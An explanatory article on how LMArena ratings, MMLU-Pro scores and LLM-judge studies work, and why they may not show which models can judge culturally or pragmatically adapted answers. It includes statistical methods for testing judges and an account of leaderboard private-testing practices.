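# Why leaderboard rankings such as LMArena and MMLU-Pro may not show which AI models can judge cultural and pragmatic quality

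## What are LMArena ratings, MMLU-Pro scores and LLM judges?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a developer prompts to grade other models' answers. Judges let developers test a chatbot on thousands of open-ended requests without paying people to read every reply. When developers choose a judge, the easiest evidence to find is on public leaderboards, which rank models by general ability. Two of the best known are LMArena, a website where the public votes between anonymous answers, and MMLU-Pro, a long multiple-choice exam. It is much less clear whether a high rank on either one shows that a model can judge answers, especially for cultural or pragmatic quality, which roughly means whether an answer suits the person who will read it.

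### How votes become an LMArena rating

A visitor to LMArena types any request and sees answers from two models side by side. The site picks the models and hides their names until the visitor has voted. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but those votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

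LMArena does not define "better" for its voters. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that a consistent grading scheme would be hard to impose on so many different voters, so the site asks only for a preference. One voter may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone or a tidy layout, and all of these votes count toward the same rating.

The site has changed its name twice. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) launched it as Chatbot Arena in a May 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*. It was then a project of LMSYS, a research group with roots at several universities. It later moved to its own website as LMArena, and in January 2026 it officially shortened its name to Arena.

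At first the site used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Elo works through the games one at a time, moving both players' ratings after each result. In December 2023, as LMSYS announced in a *Chatbot Arena* update (2023), the site switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together and gives steadier ratings. Bradley-Terry assigns each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and assumes that $m$ beats $m'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{\xi_{m'}-\xi_m})$. A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are most likely. To put the results in the familiar chess range, Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which leaves the predictions as they were. With the strengths expressed in powers of ten, as in chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

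$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. Only the difference matters. If A leads B by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125; ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57. So a 50-point lead means that voters should prefer A in about 57% of comparisons. If B in turn leads C by 50 points, the model predicts that A will beat C about 64% of the time, even if A and C have never met. That is the convenience of the method, and also a strong assumption, since one number has to stand for every kind of request and every kind of voter.

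Some ratings are more certain than others. Chiang and colleagues describe a sampling rule that favours the pairs of models where another vote would reduce uncertainty most, with a correction so that frequent pairings do not distort the scores. They also put a confidence interval around each rating. They define a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank when there is not enough evidence from the votes to separate them.

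By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, reported a total of over 3 million votes. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of another Gemini 4 model, and the fifteenth model was rated 1,493.

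Those gaps are small. By the formula, a seven-point lead means winning 51% of comparisons, and the 34-point lead of first place over fifteenth means winning 55%. The spread used to be wider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, records that in May 2023 the best model with private weights led the best freely downloadable one by 174 points, a win rate of about 73%. A developer who picks the first model over the tenth today relies on a slight difference in how often people like its answers, which is a separate matter from how well it can judge.

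### What MMLU-Pro tests

MMLU-Pro is a set of 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subject areas, including mathematics, physics, law, history, psychology and health. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Most questions (83%) have ten options, and the average is 9.47, so random guessing would score roughly 10%.

MMLU-Pro's predecessor, MMLU, had four options per question and covered 57 subjects. It was the standard test of a language model's knowledge for a few years, until the leading models' scores bunched together near the top. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and more than a year later its strongest rivals were still at 86% or 87%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributed this partly to flaws in the test. Having only three wrong options left room for shortcuts, many questions needed recall and hardly any reasoning, and some had wrong answer keys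 or no valid answer. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved scores by 4 to 5 percentage points, enough to reorder the leaderboard.

To build MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its developers ran eight small models on the MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added problems from a science and engineering website and from two collections of university-level questions. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra wrong options to give each question ten options. Because some of these "wrong" options could be right, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged suspicious ones, and human experts made the final decision.

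In the standard set-up, the model sees five worked examples from the subject, reasons step by step, and ends with a letter. A short program extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. If the program finds no letter, it picks an option at random. It does not grade the reasoning itself.

MMLU-Pro separated models more clearly than MMLU. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Changing the prompt moved scores by about 2 points, less than on MMLU. GPT-4o led at launch with 72.6%. Wang and colleagues traced 39% of a set of 120 GPT-4o errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. The test was built to expose these failures, all of which are failures to find a correct answer. The questions also come largely from English-language academic sources, so the knowledge they test has a cultural slant.

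MMLU-Pro has since become too easy for the best models, as MMLU did before it. In early 2026 the top fifteen models all scored 87% or more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI. VentureBeat reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis removed the test from its main intelligence index at the start of 2026, and the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it under "Legacy Evaluations". The top result on the firm's *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page is 89.8%, held by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from November 2025, so the firm has probably stopped running the newest models on the test. MMLU-Pro scores can still separate weak models from strong ones, but they hardly distinguish among the models a developer would seriously consider as a judge in late 2026.

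### Language models as judges

A program can grade a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but no key exists for open-ended requests, such as writing a travel article or a letter of complaint. Older automatic measures compare a response's wording with a reference answer, which works badly when many different responses could be good. So the judge has to be either a human reader, who is slow and expensive, or another language model.

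Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of the second choice. They describe two basic formats:

- In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a request and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie.
- In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score.

Either format can include a reference solution for the judge to check against. Pairwise comparison is better at catching small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they may shift when the developer changes the judge. LLM judges save money and can also write out their reasons, which LMArena votes don't include.

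"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" gives an example in which LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B further trained on conversations, answer an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both correctly answered that the money supply increases. When asked for three ways this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated itself, while Vicuna gave three developed examples. GPT-4, as judge, preferred Vicuna, and most readers would agree. But Vicuna's first example suggests that the purchases may push mortgage rates up, when buying bonds normally pushes rates down. GPT-4 still described the answer as "relevant and accurate", so its verdict was reasonable even though its stated reasons were partly wrong.

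The main experiment used MT-bench, a new set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. It compared GPT-4's choices with about 3,000 expert votes on these requests and about 3,000 public votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

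That result did much to make LLM judges respectable, and they are now routine. At least three of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index use a language model for some of the grading. But the result dates from 2023, concerns a model long since overtaken, and covers agreement on general preference. None of the eight categories was about fitting an answer to a particular culture, so a judge could reach 80% agreement whether it was good or bad at judging cultural fit.

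The same study found that the judges had biases unrelated to quality. Zheng and colleagues showed each judge two very similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Inconsistent verdicts usually favoured the first answer, though some pairs were so similar that people could not have chosen between them either. In another test, the researchers padded lists by restating every item in new words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure. The usual remedy for the order effect is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only when both verdicts match.

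More recent work suggests that pairwise judging can rank models well, at least when questions have a correct answer. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) removed the options from 492 MMLU-Pro questions and collected free-form answers from 12 models. It then had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, pick the more trustworthy of two answers without seeing the answer key. Bradley-Terry scores computed from these choices put the models in almost the same order as their true accuracy. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.9. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the pairwise method put 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% when the same judge marked answers right or wrong one at a time.

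A fairly weak judge can thus rank models well if it makes thousands of comparisons, because its errors can average out. Remeli and Hardt could show this only because each question had a right answer, so they could check the ranking. There is no answer key for much of what makes an answer good for a particular reader.

### Adapted and unadapted responses

Pragmatics is the study of how the meaning and appropriateness of language depend on context. It covers what a sentence implies beyond its literal content, how polite it is, and what relationship it assumes between the people involved. Refusals are a good example of how these conventions differ between cultures.

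Suppose a company asks a chatbot to draft an email turning down a supplier's offer. One draft thanks the supplier, says the company has decided not to go ahead, and gives the price as the reason. Another thanks the supplier for many years of cooperation, apologises for the trouble, says the proposal would be "difficult" at present, and hopes for another chance to work together. A supplier in the Netherlands would probably find the first draft clear and courteous, but might take "difficult" in the second as an invitation to negotiate and reply with a lower price. A long-standing supplier in Japan would probably understand "difficult" as a no and could find the first draft abrupt. These are only tendencies, and a young founder in Osaka may well prefer the first draft.

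An adapted response is an answer whose content, conventions or tone are fitted to its reader's culture or situation. An unadapted response answers the same request with otherwise similar quality, but without that fit. The labels depend on the reader as well as the text, so the direct email is adapted for the Dutch supplier and unadapted for the Japanese one. The quality must be similar because if the unadapted email also misstated the price, a judge could reject it for that error rather than for its tone.

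A developer needs a judge that reliably scores adapted responses above unadapted ones, an ability called discrimination. Neither leaderboard measures it. LMArena ranks models by how often people prefer their answers, and MMLU-Pro ranks them by how well they answer test questions. A judge instead has to read two emails that other models wrote and recognise which one suits a supplier it cannot ask.

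Writing well and judging well may still go together. Whatever lets a model write a good Japanese refusal would presumably help it recognise one. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4, the strongest of the three judges, was also the most consistent and the least often misled by padding. If that pattern holds for cultural and pragmatic quality, a leaderboard is a sensible way to choose a judge.

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when they asked it directly, yet misjudged other models' answers to the same problem because the wrong solutions misled it. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution to compare against. Nobody can write a reference solution for the refusal email that would be right for both suppliers,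 so the judge has to know the reader's conventions and apply them to a draft that may look good.

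## How can one test whether a judge tells adapted responses from unadapted ones?

The direct way to test a judge is to show it pairs of answers for which local readers have already picked the better-suited one, and to count how often it picks the same one. With the refusal email to the Japanese supplier, a developer would:

1. Write two drafts that refuse the same offer for the same reason, and vary only what carries the adaptation, such as the directness of the "no".
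2. Ask several readers like the supplier, separately, which draft suits the situation better, and drop the pair if they don't clearly agree.
3. Remove labels, file names and anything else that gives away which draft is which.
4. Tell the judge who the reader is and ask which draft suits that reader better, then ask again with the drafts in the opposite order.
5. Compare the judge's choices with the readers' choices.

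If the judge will later grade answers one at a time, the developer should also have it score each draft separately, since single scores can miss small differences.

### Writing and checking the pairs

Language models can do much of the writing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built 8,576 test sets covering ten cultures to test reward models, which score answers while other models are being trained and so do much the same job as a judge. A strong model wrote the good answers using correct notes on the culture, and models given notes that didn't match wrote the bad ones. Human annotators then checked 200 sets per culture, with over 80% agreement. The method is quick, but the bad answers tend to contain factual errors, which a judge can catch through knowledge alone. Neither refusal email contains a false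 statement, so that kind of pair is harder to write and probably harder to judge.

Models used to check a test can agree with people on most items and still miss most of those whose labels people don't support. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, had models check pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. When three recent models chose the more natural sentence, they matched the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But for 19 of the pairs, people did not support the label that the test's designers intended. The models caught only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person caught 47%.

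The models also rejected pairs that people supported. Across the English pairs and a larger set in Quebec French, those rejected by the study's main model filter were 18.9 percentage points harder for ten small open models than the pairs it kept. A developer who relies on a model to check pairs is therefore likely to delete the cases where models and people disagree, which the test needs most. Tang and Qu studied grammar, but there is little reason to expect models to check cultural fit more reliably.

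The order swap in step 4 prevents a judge from scoring well by always picking the same position. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes an early version of its benchmark, since withdrawn, that always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score. The current version presents each pair in both orders, and that judge gets exactly 50%.

### Length, fluency and cultural keywords

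A judge can also pick the adapted draft for the wrong reason. Adapted drafts are often longer, because courtesy and context add words. In the human votes that JudgeSense draws on, people preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so a judge that only counted words would have done well. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed this advantage by including equal numbers of pairs in which the better response was longer and pairs in which it was shorter. They then tested some rules that require no understanding. Always picking the longer response scored 50.8%. In a separate task, where the judge picks the more relevant of two passages, choosing the one that shared more words with the query scored 54.0%. Such rules take very little compute, so any developer can try them before paying for a judge.

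Fluency is harder to balance, because measuring it also requires a judge. In *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a benchmark for fitting a chatbot's style to individual users, a large Qwen model and a much smaller one answered 100 requests without any information about the user. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then graded how well each answer fitted a randomly chosen user profile. The large model averaged 4.87 out of 10 and the small one 3.41, although neither could have adapted its answers to the profile, so the judge was partly rewarding general quality.

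In a second run, the large model was told to write as if it knew the user well, though it still had no information about them. The judge, which had no user profile to check the responses against, raised the model's personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 but lowered its overall quality score from 8.06 to 6.46.

A judge may mistake cultural keywords for adaptation, as when an email opens with a remark about cherry blossom and then refuses as bluntly as before. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models for this mistake with 100 examples each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In some answers they changed the cultural content but left the explicit cultural label in place. In others they kept the content but removed the label, switched the language or rephrased the sentences. The best models' scores changed mainly when the content changed, while the weaker models' scores depended more on the label,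 language and phrasing. A developer can build a similar check into the test pairs by adding cultural keywords to some unadapted drafts and removing them from some adapted ones.

Another control is to use each pair twice, for two different readers. If Dutch readers confirm that the direct email suits them and Japanese readers confirm that the indirect one does, the right choice changes while the drafts stay the same. A judge that always prefers the same draft, whether for its length, polish or keywords, scores 50%. This control doesn't catch stereotyping, since a judge that always picks the indirect draft for anyone in Japan would pass. Some pairs should therefore involve people like the young founder in Osaka who prefers the direct one.

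APM uses a reward that is mathematically related to this control. APM assigns style preferences to its simulated users at random, so each trait is as likely to count against an answer as for it. An answer's reward is a sum of the judge's scores, each weighted by one of these random preferences. The weights average zero and don't depend on the answer, so an answer written without knowledge of the user has an expected reward of zero, no matter how biased the judge is.

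### From choices and scores to a result

Pairwise accuracy is the natural measure for side-by-side choices. It is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the adapted response. A tie counts as half a correct pick, and the simplest way to handle a verdict that changes when the two responses swap places is to count it as a tie. Guessing then scores 50% on average.

For separate scores, the first thing to look at is the score gap, the mean score of the adapted drafts minus the mean score of the unadapted ones. A gap of half a point is large if the judge's scores hardly vary and small if they jump around, so the standardised gap $d$ divides it by the spread:

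$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{adapted}}-\bar{x}_{\text{unadapted}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation (SD) of the scores within each group, pooled if the two groups differ.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adapted response scores higher than a randomly chosen unadapted one, again with ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, then

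$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Here is an invented example. Two judges score the same adapted and unadapted emails from 1 to 5:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, adapted | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Mean score, unadapted | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| SD in each group | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score gap | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Standardised gap $d$ | 0.2 | 1.0 |
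| AUC (approximate) | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Judge B is better than judge A at telling adapted emails from unadapted ones. Given one of each, chosen at random, judge B scores the adapted email higher about 76% of the time. Judge A does so only about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Judge B is harsher and still makes many mistakes, and judge A may look more reliable because its scores vary less and usually stay the same if the developer runs it again. But judge A is consistent because it gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and a judge that gave everything a 5 would be perfectly consistent without telling any emails apart.

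AUC compares emails across different requests, while pairwise accuracy compares the two drafts of the same email. If judge A could give decimal marks and always scored the adapted draft exactly 0.1 higher than its partner, it would get every pair right with the same $d$ of 0.2. With whole marks, even if judge A never scored the adapted draft lower, a mean gap of 0.1 would mean ties on at least 90% of the pairs and a pairwise accuracy of at most 55%. Pairwise accuracy is the better guide if the judge will compare answers to the same request, and AUC is better if it will mark different answers against a common standard.

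### Agreement with readers

Sometimes readers label each response "suitable" or "unsuitable" instead of choosing between two. The obvious measure is how often the judge gives the same label, but two raters who call nearly everything suitable will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. If the judge and the readers each call 90% of responses suitable, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only about 0.17. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges, uses the term "kappa deflation" for the gap between the two figures.

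Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. If one rater calls all 50 responses suitable and another calls 49 suitable, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. Matched pairs largely avoid the problem, since half the responses are adapted.

With more than two labels, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) used one to choose a judge for culturally varied tests of AI behaviour. Five people in each of 12 countries read short exchanges and marked whether a problem behaviour by the AI, such as stereotyping, was fully present, partly present or absent. Four candidate judges then labelled the same exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the local majorities, with a weighted kappa of 0.633,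 but the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash because it reached 0.631 at a much lower cost. Its label matched the majority's exactly only 67.7% of the time.

Rank correlation answers a different need, comparing two orderings. It can show whether a judge ranks a set of responses as readers do, or whether a leaderboard ranks a set of judges as a matched-pair test does. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

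$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $D_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. With five judges, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, but swapping the first and the last gives −0.6. A correlation over a handful of models is therefore fragile. Zhang and colleagues used 20 reward models to compare scores on their benchmark with the quality of the answers that each model later selected on other cultural tests. The correlation was strong, whereas a translated benchmark of general ability correlated only weakly with the same results.

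### Scores that bunch near the top

Judge A's numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Judges rate most answers highly when they score each one on its own. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 open models score every response ten times. Two of the larger judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale.

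This produces many ties. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of cases. If ties also count as correct, the figure rises to 92.6%, so more than two-fifths of the pairs were ties. Reporting the second figure would make the judge look excellent even though it often can't tell the responses apart. A ten-point scale cut ties to about 27% but increased the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. Scores also varied between runs. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in only 70% to 80% of runs, and others did so in 40% to 50%.

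A partial remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model puts a 60% probability on "4" and 40% on "5", it will usually print 4, but the weighted average is 4.4. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or improved on ordinary ten-point scores, raising pairwise accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. In the tie experiment, the "correct" preferences also came from GPT-4 and concerned general quality.

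Two studies of cultural tasks also found that LLM judges scored more generously than humans. In *DIWALI* (2025), which covers the adaptation of texts to Indian culture, two small LLM judges gave higher marks for cultural relevance than five human raters did. The humans' highest average for any model was only 2.68 on a six-point scale. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on 1,238 open-ended answers, and the model gave higher marks on every measure. It gave every answer from one of the seven systems full marks on two measures. Generous scoring alone doesn't make a judge worse at telling responses apart, since adding a point to every score leaves $d$ and AUC unchanged. It becomes a problem when scores reach the top of the scale, because answers of different quality can then get the same mark.

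### Checking a judge against opposites and constant answers

A developer can rule out some weak judges before recruiting any readers. Spohn and colleagues needed a judge of style and found that existing judge benchmarks mostly covered helpfulness and safety, so they made their own test using ten style principles, such as "casual", "persuasive" and "gentle". Each candidate judge scored the same set of chatbot responses twice per principle on a scale from 1 to 10, once for how well they followed the principle and once for how well they avoided it.

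A response's two scores should add up to about 11, so one that gets 8 for being casual should get about 3 for avoiding a casual style. A judge that gives 8 both times is probably rewarding something else, such as good writing. The researchers therefore checked how far the totals strayed from 11 on average, and whether the two scores moved in opposite directions from one response to the next, with a correlation near −1. Both checks are necessary, because a judge that always gave 5 for one and 6 for the other would have perfect totals while telling the responses apart no better than judge A. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b, which did well on both checks and ran much faster than the two Qwen models of similar quality.

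The same idea applies to culture. A developer could ask a judge how well an email suits the Japanese supplier and, separately, how poorly it suits them. But this check uses no human labels, so a judge with a consistent but mistaken idea of Japanese manners would pass. The check can rule out bad judges, but only local readers can confirm that a judge is good.

JudgeSense provides another easy comparison, a "judge" that gives the same answer every time. In one of its four tasks, 25 models rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, and Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the ratings with those of experts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the experts' rating on 45.2% of the summaries. Answering "4" every time would have matched 34.8%. Only six of the 25 models reached 40%. When the task was to pick the more relevant passage, every model scored above 70%, compared with 50% for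 a constant answer. Cultural fit seems closer to coherence than to relevance because it is a matter of degree. However, exact matching is a harsh standard on a five-point scale, and a model that is often one point off may still rank the summaries sensibly.

The benchmark mainly tested whether judges change their verdicts when only the wording of the instruction changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked each question twice in the same words and again in different words, so that they could subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 18 percentage points on coherence and by about 3 to 6 points on the other tasks. When they reduced the coherence ratings to "high" and "low", 59% of the effect disappeared, which is a reason to have judges choose between two drafts rather than give a five-point score. Stability doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge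 that gets every item wrong in the same way under both wordings still receives a perfect stability score.

### When a judge's errors distort a comparison

Developers usually want a judge to show which of two chatbots adapts better, and the judge's errors can change that result. Two rates describe the errors of a judge that only passes or fails answers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of suitable answers that it passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unsuitable answers that it fails. Youden's $J$ is $q_1+q_0-1$. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and therefore a $J$ of 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by $J$ or by the average of the two rates, which ranks judges in the same order. Plain accuracy can favour a poor judge when most answers are suitable or most are unsuitable.

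If a chatbot's true share of suitable answers is $\theta$, the share that the judge passes is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=(1-q_0)+J\theta$$

If $J$ is 0.4 and the judge has the same error rates for both chatbots, a true lead of 10 percentage points shows up as a lead of 4 for the same chatbot. If the judge's error rates differ between the chatbots, the wrong one can appear to lead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested Mistral Large as a judge on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true result. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A standard correction that used one set of error rates for both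 models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. A method that used human-labelled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

Without the answer key, nobody would have known that the first result was backwards. Cultural fit has no answer key, so the local readers' labels have to serve as one, and they need to cover answers from every chatbot in the comparison. The developer needs more labels to detect smaller differences.

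## What does an arena rating leave out?

An LMArena rating averages people's votes over every kind of request and voter, so a trait that decides only a few comparisons barely changes it. The rating can therefore be a poor guide to tact and tone, even though it comes from human votes rather than exam answers.

Suppose two models are equally good except that model A is better at cultural fit, and that cultural fit decides 2% of the votes between them. If A wins 70% of those votes and half of the rest, its overall win rate is

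$$0.98\times0.50+0.02\times0.70=0.504$$

Suppose cultural or pragmatic judgment matters in 2% of comparisons between two models, and model A wins 70% of those and half of the rest. The rating formula converts a win rate $p$ into a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, so A leads by about 3 points. If A won all of the votes in that 2%, it would still lead by only 7, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Now suppose model B lays out its answers a little more clearly, layout matters in half of all comparisons, and B wins 55% of those. That gives B 17 points, which puts it ahead. The 2% is invented and the true share may be higher, but even at 10%, winning 70% of those votes would give A a lead of only 14 points.

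Leads this small are also hard to detect. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes between two equal models, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 rating points. Cutting that margin to 7 rating points takes nearly 10,000 votes.

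Averaging also cancels out opposite preferences. In the example of the two refusal emails, if half the voters like direct refusals and half like indirect ones, a model that always refuses directly and one that always refuses indirectly will win equally often, though each is wrong for half its readers. If 80% of voters like direct refusals, the always-direct model beats the always-indirect one 80% of the time without adapting to anyone. A model that adapted to each reader would write the same direct email for that 80%, so it could beat the always-direct model outright only among the remaining 20%.

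The person who votes may not be the person the text is meant for. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that on most of the site's leaderboards, though not the video ones, the voter is the person who wrote the request. So the employee who asked for the refusal email picks the winner, and the supplier in Japan never sees either draft. An employee who doesn't know Japanese business conventions could easily vote for the draft that would offend the supplier.

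### Who votes, and on what

Arena describes its voters as a "diverse global community" that includes AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Its FAQ gives no figures for their countries, ages or first languages.

Arena data shows which languages people use, but language is only a rough guide to culture, since an English request may come from Lagos, Delhi or Leeds. In the public LMArena sample used in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), about 58% of the requests were in English. The rest were in twelve other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and German.

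LMArena also ranks models using votes from a single language. For choosing a model to write to Japanese suppliers, a Japanese ranking is a better starting point than the overall one. But it still combines votes on refusal emails with votes on Japanese coding and mathematics questions, which dilute them. It also has fewer votes, so its margins of error are wider.

In November 2025 LMArena also added eight occupational leaderboards, for fields such as software, medicine, law and business. The closest to cultural and pragmatic quality is "Writing, Literature, & Language", which doesn't separate tone or fit from other aspects of good writing. A separate leaderboard for expert-level requests uses only 5.5% of all prompts.

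The mix of requests behind the ratings has also changed. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ratings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into comparisons. These chats contain more coding, more instruction following, and more long and difficult requests. Voters in them also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so LMArena added terms to its rating model to correct for these new biases. The shift towards coding remains, so questions of tone probably make up a smaller share of the votes than before.

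### What style control removes

LMArena uses a similar method, called style control, to separate the content of an answer from its formatting. The version that Remeli and Hardt use adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_j-\theta_i-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the models' strengths, and $\mathbf{x}$ describes how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. The weights $\mathbf{w}$, estimated from the votes, show how much each feature helps an answer win. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage and the strengths no longer include it.

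This makes it harder to climb the leaderboard with long, heavily formatted answers. But none of the four features measures politeness, indirectness or the relationship between writer and reader. The statistical model also estimates one set of weights for everyone. If Japanese readers like a longer, more courteous refusal and Dutch readers like a shorter one, a single length weight averages the two preferences. It may even discount an adapted draft whose extra words add courtesy.

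In August 2025, LMArena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard because it had found that style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### Private testing and unequal exposure

A rating also depends on which version of a model the company submits. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the site.

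Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that private testing was common among a few large companies, which could test many variants and publish only the best score. The study analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Its researchers counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

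Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even if the variants are equally good, because each measured rating $\hat\beta_k$ includes some luck:

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)]>E[\hat\beta_k]$$

The size of the gain from testing multiple variants is in dispute. The study gives inconsistent figures for its simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

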